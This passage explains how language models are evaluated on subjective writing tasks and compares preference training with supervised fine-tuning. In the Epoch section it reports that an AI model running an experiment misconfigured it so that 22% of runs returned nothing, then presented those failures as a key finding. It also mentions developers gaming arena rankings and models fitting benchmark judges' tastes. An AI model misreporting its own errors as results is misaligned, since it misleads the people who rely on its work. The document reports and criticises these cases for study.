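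DeepSeek discloses more about a smaller test of 30 office tasks, in which people compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which was which. They assessed task completion, instruction following, content and formatting. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the comparisons, which DeepSeek calls its "non-loss rate". This figure doesn't show whether V4-Pro won more often than it lost, because a model that won 30% of comparisons, tied 33% and lost 37% would have the same rate.

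### Public arenas

In a public arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one before learning their names. The best-known site opened as Chatbot Arena in May 2023 and later became LMArena. By May 2025, it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025).

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, the same one that developers use to fit reward models. Here each model has one rating $R$, instead of each answer having its own score. The expected win rate is

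$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 50 points means 57%. Because rating differences add up, the site can also compare models that have never been paired directly, as long as voters' preferences are consistent across opponents.

Voters also tend to favour long answers with headings, bold text and lists. To correct for this, an arena can add style to the model:

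$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a model's score on the natural-logarithm scale, $\ell$ is the length of its answer, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length, which the arena estimates from the votes. The arena adds similar terms for headings and lists. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 on this scale. If A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of that gap, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

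The correction treats length as irrelevant to quality, which isn't always true. The warm letter to Anna is longer than the brief one partly because it recalls Martin's Sunday calls, and a reader may like it for that reason. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the credit the letter deserves. Looking at both the raw and the adjusted ratings is safest.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made the most serious criticism of the site, which was that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one with the best score. The Bradley-Terry ratings assume an unbiased sample of results, and picking the highest of many scores breaks this assumption. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The largest number of private variants the paper found from one provider was 27.

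The operators rejected much of this. According to The Decoder, they disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage, and stressed that only the released model is ranked. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the selection bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. If a provider tests more than ten at the same time, the released model's score is to stay "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

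Fresh votes solve part of the problem. With 2,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points, so the luckiest of 20 identical models would score about 15 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would roughly halve that overestimate, and further votes would continue to reduce it.

But a gain of 50 points is too large to come from luck alone unless each variant gets far fewer votes. It could also come from real differences in how much the arena's visitors like the variants, in which case fresh votes would confirm the winner's score. The developer would still have had 20 attempts at pleasing those visitors, while a competitor may have had one. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operators' first reply did not address this. In his view, letting vendors retract the other variants' scores encourages them to game the system and hides how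 reliably they build good models.

The platform, now called Arena, keeps the reply on its site and still defends private testing for every provider within the limits of the system. So a rating can accurately record what visitors prefer and still be a poor guide to how a developer's next model will do on somebody else's letters. Visitors also judge replies to their own messages, where Shapira and colleagues expect flattery to be worst.

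### Comparing models with professionals

Comparing two models shows which is better, but both could be bad. Comparing their work with a professional's is more useful because it also shows whether either model does the task as well as someone who does it for a living. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from a range of occupations, such as writing legal briefs and sales forecasts. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how experts compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or the two were equally good.

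Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts shortly after the benchmark's release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. The Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, has a similar standard but gives very different results. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for the earlier Opus 4.8. A claim that a model matches professionals therefore means little unless the tasks are specified.

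Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October edition of these tests in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

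*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models' work against rubrics that set out what Epoch expects of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. It reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that all of their work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric can count this error as a few missed criteria, even though it ruins the experiment.

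The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart from the same request.

A second edition followed in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

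A 17-point gap between models with nearly equal benchmark scores is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks fail to measure some part of open-ended work. The exact numbers are less reliable, because they come from a handful of tasks at one organisation. The claim that no model passed any task depends on how Epoch chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the October edition because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult but makes the remaining scores a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work models can do.

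### Language models as judges

Human judges may need several minutes to compare two stories, so developers often use a model judge instead. Comparing answers in pairs is more sensitive to small differences, while marking each answer against a rubric gives a score that doesn't depend on another answer and shows where the answer lost marks.

On matters of taste, as WritingPreferenceBench showed, a model judge often does little better than chance, and an unreliable judge makes real differences look smaller. Suppose people would prefer the new version's letters 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with people on 65% of pairs, with errors equally likely in both directions. The measured win rate is then

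$$0.65 \times 0.60 + 0.35 \times 0.40 = 0.53$$

Distinguishing a 53% win rate from an even split takes about 1,070 comparisons, compared with 97 for a 60% win rate. Model verdicts are inexpensive, so a developer can often collect the extra ones. But more verdicts don't help when the judge's errors favour one side, and three such biases are common.

*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because it comes first or second. The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. This removes the bias but loses information. If a judge were as inconsistent as GPT-5.2 was on WritingPreferenceBench, nearly half of its verdicts would become ties.

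*Length and style bias* is a preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench measures it with pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a mistake. In its easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer is the more elaborate. Weng and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
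|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.1% | 80.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with a rubric, an overall mark and programmed checks | 90.6% | 87.8% | 82.1% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy falls by 16 points when style favours the wrong answer. Combining several kinds of marking makes the Qwen judge more accurate at every level, but its accuracy still drops by 8.5 points between the easy and the hard pairs. The combination helps most with exact instructions, raising the judge's accuracy on that part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 34.4% to 53.8%. This is probably because a program can count words more reliably than a language model can. Style bias is harder to detect in a test of taste, because neither answer contains a mistake that would show which one should have won.

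*Self-preference* is a judge's preference for its own writing. In the November study, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer can reduce the problem by using a judge from another company, or a panel of judges from several. But models from different companies often write alike, so the judges on a panel may all favor the same kind of prose.

The best protection against a model judge's errors is to have people judge some of the same pairs of answers. Suppose the new version's win rate is 62% on 2,000 requests, according to a model judge. The team also asks people to judge 200 of those requests. On these 200, the win rate is 54% according to people and 61% according to the model judge. The model judge's figure is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 requests is 55%.

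The value of this correction depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the 200 pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is better than the 7 points from the human verdicts alone. If they disagree on 35%, the margin is more than 8 points, and the team would do better to ignore the model judge and use only the 200 human verdicts.

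### Benchmarks for writing and advice

Developers also use published benchmarks, because shared prompts and judging rules let them compare their models with others. Four appear often in reports on subjective tasks. In WritingBench and HealthBench, as in the rubric experiments, a model judge marks each answer against criteria for its prompt. The other two work as follows:

- *Arena-Hard v2* includes 250 creative-writing requests from Chatbot Arena's users. A model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is close to a win rate.
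- *Creative Writing v3* has 32 story prompts, which each model answers several times. A model judge marks the stories against a list of qualities, and the benchmark also ranks models by pairwise comparison.

A benchmark becomes *saturated* when good models all score near the top, so the score no longer separates them. Arena-Hard's creative part shows signs of this. If its scores are win rates, MiMo-V2-Flash's drop from 90.1 to 86.2 during distillation corresponds to about 65 rating points, while a drop of the same size from 53.9 to 50 would correspond to only 27. Large changes in quality therefore look small near the ceiling, and with 250 prompts a drop of 3.9 points is hard to tell from chance. Replacing the baseline with a stronger model would give scores some room to rise, but the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

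Creative Writing v3 has a different problem, which shows up when Weng and colleagues train small open models with their combined reward:

| Model | Arena-Hard v2, before and after | Creative Writing v3, before and after | WritingBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 to 22.0 | 59.4 to 79.8 | 70.0 to 76.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.6 to 38.5 | 77.3 to 82.6 | 74.4 to 79.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28.3 to 47.8 | 80.4 to 83.3 | 76.3 to 81.4 |

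After training, the three models score within 3.5 points of one another on Creative Writing v3, where repeated runs of the same model vary by 1 to 2 points. On Arena-Hard they are still up to 26 points apart. The small models may have learned to write nearly as well as the larger ones, or the models may have learned what the benchmark's judge likes. The second explanation is possible because the training reward, in which a model marks stories for listed qualities and overall impression, closely resembles the benchmark's scoring. Only human readers could determine which explanation is right.

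WritingBench scores also fall within a narrow range. Changing rubrics during training barely raised them, so a team that looked only at WritingBench would have missed the improvement that human judges saw in the video scripts.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, left models more room to improve when OpenAI introduced it in 2025. GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's stronger o3 scored 60%. Its criteria are more concrete than those for fiction, and doctors wrote them independently of any model. Even so, answers can score higher and still have the padding and errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found after rubric training.

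### Matching the method to the task

A high benchmark score is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer test, but the closer test should use the team's own requests and readers. The best method depends on what the answer has to do:

| Task or purpose | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with exact limits, such as a maximum length | Programmed checks, alongside a test of quality | A dreadful answer can pass every check |
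| Medical or technical advice | Rubrics written by experts, with a model judge and human spot checks | The rubric may leave out faults such as padding |
| Letters and other everyday writing | Blind comparisons by the kind of people who will read them | Small differences need hundreds of comparisons |
| Fiction and poetry | Blind comparisons by trained writers, with general readers reported separately | Expert time is expensive, and experts disagree |
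| Choosing between versions during development | A model judge that sees both orders, corrected with a human sample | The judge may share the model's tastes |
| General conversation | Arena votes, with and without a length correction | Developers can select the variant that voters like best |
| Long professional projects | An employer's own standard, or comparison with a professional's work | Each task takes so long to grade that samples are small |
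| Flattery | Prompts in which the user holds a mistaken or doubtful view | On matters of taste, agreement may be sincere |
| Sameness | Many answers to the same prompt, compared for meaning | Varied answers may be worse answers |

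## Preference training compared with plain supervised fine-tuning

A developer who has fine-tuned a model on good letters can add preference training, which costs more and tends to make the letters more alike. Researchers have often reported that it beats supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, but some gave the SFT model a much smaller budget or tuned it less carefully.

### What a fair comparison needs

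To compare preference training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), both models should start from the same base model and train on the same prompts. Otherwise, one may perform better because of its base model or prompts rather than its training method. LIMA, for example, used only SFT and matched or beat an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65% of cases, but the two had different base models, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

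The two methods should also get the same budget. Suppose a written letter costs $20 and a judgement between two letters costs $2. If preference training uses 5,000 judgements, the SFT model should get 500 extra letters. If preference training needs more compute, the developer should train the SFT model for longer.

Any model looks better when compared with a poorly tuned SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with several models trained only by SFT. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with the model they had fine-tuned on their own labellers' answers. It won 78% and 79% against two models fine-tuned on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks.

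When preference training is compared with supervised fine-tuning, the two models' answers should be similar in length, because many judges favour longer ones. The final judge should also differ from the one that supplied the reward, since training fits the model to that judge's preferences and the judge will probably overrate its answers.

### InstructGPT

The founding comparison is still InstructGPT, and people judged it. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a base model, in three sizes of up to 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and used different data for each stage:

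| Stage | Training prompts | What the labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Nothing, because the reward model scored the answers |

Even a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, so the full set has about 200,000 or more. For reinforcement learning, the team used PPO with a KL penalty. The version called InstructGPT also trained on some of the base model's original training text to preserve older skills. About 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the results are quite informative about subjective tasks, although the main win rates combine all kinds of prompt.

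In the best-known comparison, labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so this result mixes the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. To separate them, the researchers compared the largest InstructGPT with a supervised fine-tuned model of the same size. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time (±2 points).

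This lead is bigger than it looks, because the labellers often disagreed. Two labellers chose the same answer only 72.6% of the time. If the level of disagreement were the same for every pair of answers, each labeller would side with the majority about 84% of the time, so even a model whose answers the majority always preferred would win only about 84% of comparisons. On this rough calculation, a win rate of 73.4% means that the majority preferred InstructGPT's answer on about 85% of prompts.

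The SFT model was a strong baseline. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes through the example answers. Its loss on held-out answers began to rise after one pass, but further training improved human ratings. They then chose the version that their reward model scored highest, which favored the baseline. The RLHF model started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

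The team also tested whether RLHF had merely fitted the tastes of the people who ranked the training answers. They recruited a second group who had produced no training data, and this group had similar preferences among the models. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than members of the first group did. However, both groups came from the same suppliers, and neither consisted of professional writers.

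Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 12 times the 4.9 used to train the largest SFT model. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.) The rankings also cost extra money. The team didn't train an SFT model on the additional written answers that the same money would have bought, and didn't adjust the win rates for length.

RLHF also damaged some older skills. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

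| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF scored 14 points below SFT on SQuAD when trained without ordinary text, but adding that text let it beat SFT on three of the four tests. In tests on the smallest model, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength didn't restore the lost skills, and it sharply reduced the reward.

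RLHF improved some other skills. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 27% of the SFT model's answers were both true and informative under the standard prompt, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's.

### Newer gains over SFT

Most later comparisons use model judges. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues gave a Qwen base model with 30 billion parameters a small amount of SFT for basic instruction following, then ran 90 steps of GRPO with a generative reward model. The SFT model scored 41.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2. GRPO raised this to 62.0% with a reward model trained only on verdicts, and to 69.1% with one also trained on human judges' reasons.

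The margins of error are about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gain. If the scores are win rates against the same baseline, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the best version would beat the SFT model in about 76% of direct comparisons.

However, the SFT model was a weak baseline. It was the starting point for preference training, and a model that has only just learned to follow instructions might improve a lot with any further training, including more SFT. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version with equal extra SFT, so it is unknown how much of the 28-point gain depended on preferences. Their comparison of the two reward models is much fairer because both versions started from the same SFT model and went through the same training.

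In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from a stronger SFT model, based on Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Their method rewrites vague requests so that a rubric can test the answers. For instance, a question about safe testosterone levels becomes a case in which a sports doctor finds a high level in a powerlifter's blood test. A model then compares the policy's answer with a stronger model's answer and turns what the policy missed into rubric criteria. The team kept requests that the policy passed 20% to 50% of the time, which left 8,000 for GRPO training.

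The team also tried four other ways to continue from the same SFT model. The first two columns of scores come from Arena-Hard, and the last from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check:

| Training after SFT | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 51.6 | 84.0 |
| RLHF with a reward model | 25.8 | 21.4 | 78.7 |
| The same, with a length penalty | 71.4 | 42.3 | 79.6 |
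| Rewards from automatic checks | 63.8 | 42.5 | 89.4 |
| Rubrics for the original requests | 68.6 | 51.2 | 80.4 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 | 82.3 |

Only QUBRIC improved on the SFT model's creative writing. Ordinary RLHF made the writing much worse, partly because the answers grew past the benchmark's length limits. Further training with a reward can therefore easily leave a model worse than SFT did. But Wang and colleagues gained a great deal from RLHF with a different reward model, so this result doesn't show that RLHF usually fails.

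QUBRIC's gains over the SFT model are also modest, at 5.5 points on hard prompts and 7.3 on creative writing. Each corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons with that model, well below the 76% implied by Wang and colleagues' scores. QUBRIC's baseline had more thorough SFT, which may explain the difference, but the models and rewards also differ.

Four stronger models wrote the reference answers used to produce QUBRIC's rewritten requests and rubrics, so the policy learned indirectly from those answers, while the SFT baseline didn't. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the obvious control, which is to fine-tune the SFT model on the same answers. People checked 100 individual rubric marks, and model judges did the rest of the subjective scoring.

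One result does suggest that the gains go beyond a judge's preferences. MuSR is a set of reasoning problems told as stories, with fixed answers that a program can mark. QUBRIC raised the MuSR score from 64.5 to 68.8, although the team ran this test only once.

### Pairing good answers with worse ones

While developing Olmo 3, Ai2 found that fine-tuning the model further on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, made it worse. The model improved when Ai2 instead used DPO, with answers from the same stronger model as the chosen half of each pair and answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected half. Researchers call this *delta learning* because the model learns from the difference, or delta, between a good answer and a worse one.

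*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip company AMD reused Olmo 3's preference pairs to train its own model. At first, DPO made the model score lower than it had after SFT. The cause was a mechanism that balances work among the model's 64 experts, small internal networks of which only a few process each token. During DPO, this mechanism changed the top choice of expert for 54% of tokens. When the engineers switched it off, the figure fell to 5%, and DPO improved the answers. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning preference training as carefully as SFT.

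In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues tested whether a larger and a smaller model are enough to produce good preference pairs. They took a set of prompts that Ai2 had used for DPO on a small model, OLMo2-1B. Many models had written the original answers, and a model judge had ranked them. The researchers replaced these answers with ones from just two models, always treating the larger model's answer as better, and repeated this with several pairs of models.

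DPO on the original data raised OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points over SFT. With data from a single pair of models, the average fell by 0.14 points. Data from a single pair also did worse than the original data on six other models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The larger models did write better answers, but they also had habits that gave them away. If $p_c$ is the share of the larger model's answers with some feature, and $p_r$ is the share of the smaller model's, then guessing from that feature alone picks the larger model's answer with probability

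$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model ends 90% of its condolence letters with "Please reach out any time", and the smaller one ends 30% that way. A guess based only on the closing line would then pick the chosen letter in 80% of pairs, so DPO can reduce its loss by teaching the model to add the line, even if the rest of the letter doesn't improve. Adding more pairs from the same two models wouldn't help, because their closing lines would differ in the same way.

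Curci and colleagues found such habits in the real data. Qwen3-32B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 81% of pairs, and typically about 520 characters longer. Some OLMo pairs had similar lengths but different formatting. When nine models wrote the answers and no judge was used, three of four trained models improved more than they had with single pairs. Their gains were still well below those from the original data.

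The test shows that a large quality gap isn't enough and that the data should also vary in style. But it doesn't refute Ai2's result, because Curci and colleagues compared kinds of preference data, not DPO with further SFT on the chosen answers. Their models also answered without written reasoning, which Olmo 3's pairs included. Their benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, code and exact instructions, so nobody yet knows whether delta learning would produce better letters.

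### When the pairs contain little new information

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) came closer to giving SFT and DPO the same information. It used GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. In one task, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. SFT trained it on the correct label, while DPO treated the correct label as chosen and the other as rejected. Since there were only two labels, the preference pairs contained no more information than the SFT examples.

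SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. With 40,430 test questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, and the researchers ran each method only once. The methods therefore did about equally well, as expected when the data are equivalent.

The other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. In each preference pair, Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen answer and the model's own attempt was the rejected one. Three versions of DPO gained 0, 0.19 and 0.28 chrF points over SFT. Repeated runs of one model had a standard deviation of 0.28 points. chrF measures how many short strings of characters the output shares with Shakespeare's text, so a good sonnet in different words would score low.

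Neither method could achieve much with 131 training sonnets and a very small model. Feng and Yang also omit the usual reference model from the DPO loss printed in their paper. Their results are more useful as a warning that preference pairs don't automatically help. In practice, the pairs have to add something the exemplars lack, such as a judge's opinion of the model's own answers.

### Why preference training might do better

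Exemplars contain no bad answers. In their survey of SFT and reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues explain that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. If $y^*$ is the exemplar's answer, the reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator is 1 if the answer matches the exemplar exactly, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the answer's probability makes up for how rarely the model would write it. If the warm letter is the exemplar, an equally good letter with one word changed gets a reward of 0, and so does a letter that insults Martin. Preference training lowers the insulting letter's probability directly, whereas SFT can lower it only by making the exemplar and similar letters more likely. The survey cites research on reasoning tasks in which only penalising wrong answers often worked as well as full reinforcement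 learning.

SFT also trains the model to continue text written by people, but when the model writes a letter for a user, it has to continue its own text. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being one that no good writer would have used there, a 200-token letter has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token. After a mistake like this, the model is continuing text unlike its training examples, so further mistakes become more likely. When a judge scores letters the model wrote, the training data include these mistakes and show which continuations recover from them.

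Preference training can also use people's ability to recognise good answers that they couldn't write themselves. InstructGPT's labellers supplied both the written answers and the rankings, and training on the rankings still gave a large improvement over fine-tuning on the written answers alone. Judging may be easier than writing, but the result doesn't prove this, because the team collected many more rankings than written answers and used much more compute for preference training.

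A developer could tell these explanations apart by fine-tuning an extra copy of the model on the best of its own letters, as Meta did with Llama 3. If that copy did as well as a model trained with DPO on the same letters, the rejected letters would have added little. Ai2's result suggests that rejected answers add something, and the large gains from online DPO suggest that newly generated answers matter too.

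### Spreading and concentrating probability

SFT and reward training also differ in how they handle exemplars in several styles. SFT reproduces whatever mixture the exemplars contain, so if half are warm letters and half are frank ones, all well written, the model will write warm letters half the time and frank letters the other half.

Suppose that readers choose a warm letter over a frank one 70% of the time, and are equally likely to choose either of two letters in the same style. A reward model fitted to their choices scores warm letters higher than frank ones by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The table shows what the best policy does at several strengths of the KL penalty when training starts from the SFT model.

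| Training | Share of warm letters | Win rate against the SFT model | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Reward training, β = 1 | 70% | 54% | 1.8 |
| Reward training, β = 0.5 | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Reward training, β = 0.1 | more than 99.9% | 60% | 1.0 |

In the last row, the trained model wins 60% of comparisons without getting better at writing either warm or frank letters. It only writes warm letters, the more popular kind, more often, and the three readers in ten who prefer frank letters no longer get them. A 57% win rate, which QUBRIC's scores imply, could therefore come entirely from a change in the mix of styles. QUBRIC's better results on MuSR make this unlikely to be the whole explanation in its case.

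Concentrating on the more popular style helps when the less popular style is a fault. If 10% of the exemplars are clumsy and lose 95% of comparisons with the rest, a model that stops writing clumsy letters wins 54.5% of comparisons with the SFT model, and nearly every reader is better off. Reward training treats a faulty style the same way as one that is merely less popular, because the reward depends only on which kind of letter wins more often.

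SFT can produce the same concentration if the developer first deletes the frank or clumsy examples. For a fair comparison, the developer should therefore use the judge to filter the SFT examples.

### The case for plain SFT

SFT is cheaper and simpler than preference training. It needs neither a reward model nor comparisons, and the developer can see exactly which letters the model is learning from. For InstructGPT, the RLHF run used twelve times as much compute as SFT but only 1.6% as much as training GPT-3 had, so the difference matters less to a large laboratory than the ratio suggests. For a small team that starts from somebody else's open model, it could be most of the budget.

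Preference training is also riskier. Four of Zhang and colleagues' five methods lowered a good SFT model's creative-writing score, one only slightly, and AMD's first attempt at DPO also lowered its model's score. SFT can go wrong too, as Ai2 found when it fine-tuned Olmo 3 further, but it has fewer parts to get wrong. A team that can't afford to test each version with human readers may not notice that preference training has made its letters worse.

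SFT reproduces whatever variety the exemplars contain, which is another reason to prefer it for a developer who wants varied letters. The same property makes it suitable for teaching a distinctive voice. If all the exemplars come from one novelist, the model learns that novelist's habits, including ones that most judges would mark down. Training on pooled preferences would push the model back towards inoffensive prose. The experiment with novelists' styles supports this use of SFT, but only as a last step, because GPT-4o had already been through preference training.

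Much of the evidence for preference training may also reflect the judges' taste. Most of the newer gains on subjective tasks were measured by model judges, which often favour longer and more polished answers, and many of these judges were trained on similar preferences. The best evidence against this worry is InstructGPT's second group of labellers, but they judged 2020 base models trained with 2022 methods. A more convincing test would have skilled writers do a blind comparison of an SFT model and a preference-trained model with the same starting point and budget.

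The case for SFT is weakest when good examples are scarce. A novelist's works contain thousands of polished passages, but nobody has published thousands of excellent letters to colleagues whose fathers have died. A developer would have to pay people to write them, and some of the letters would be clumsy. For preference training, people would only have to say which of the model's own letters they would rather receive, and many more people could do that.
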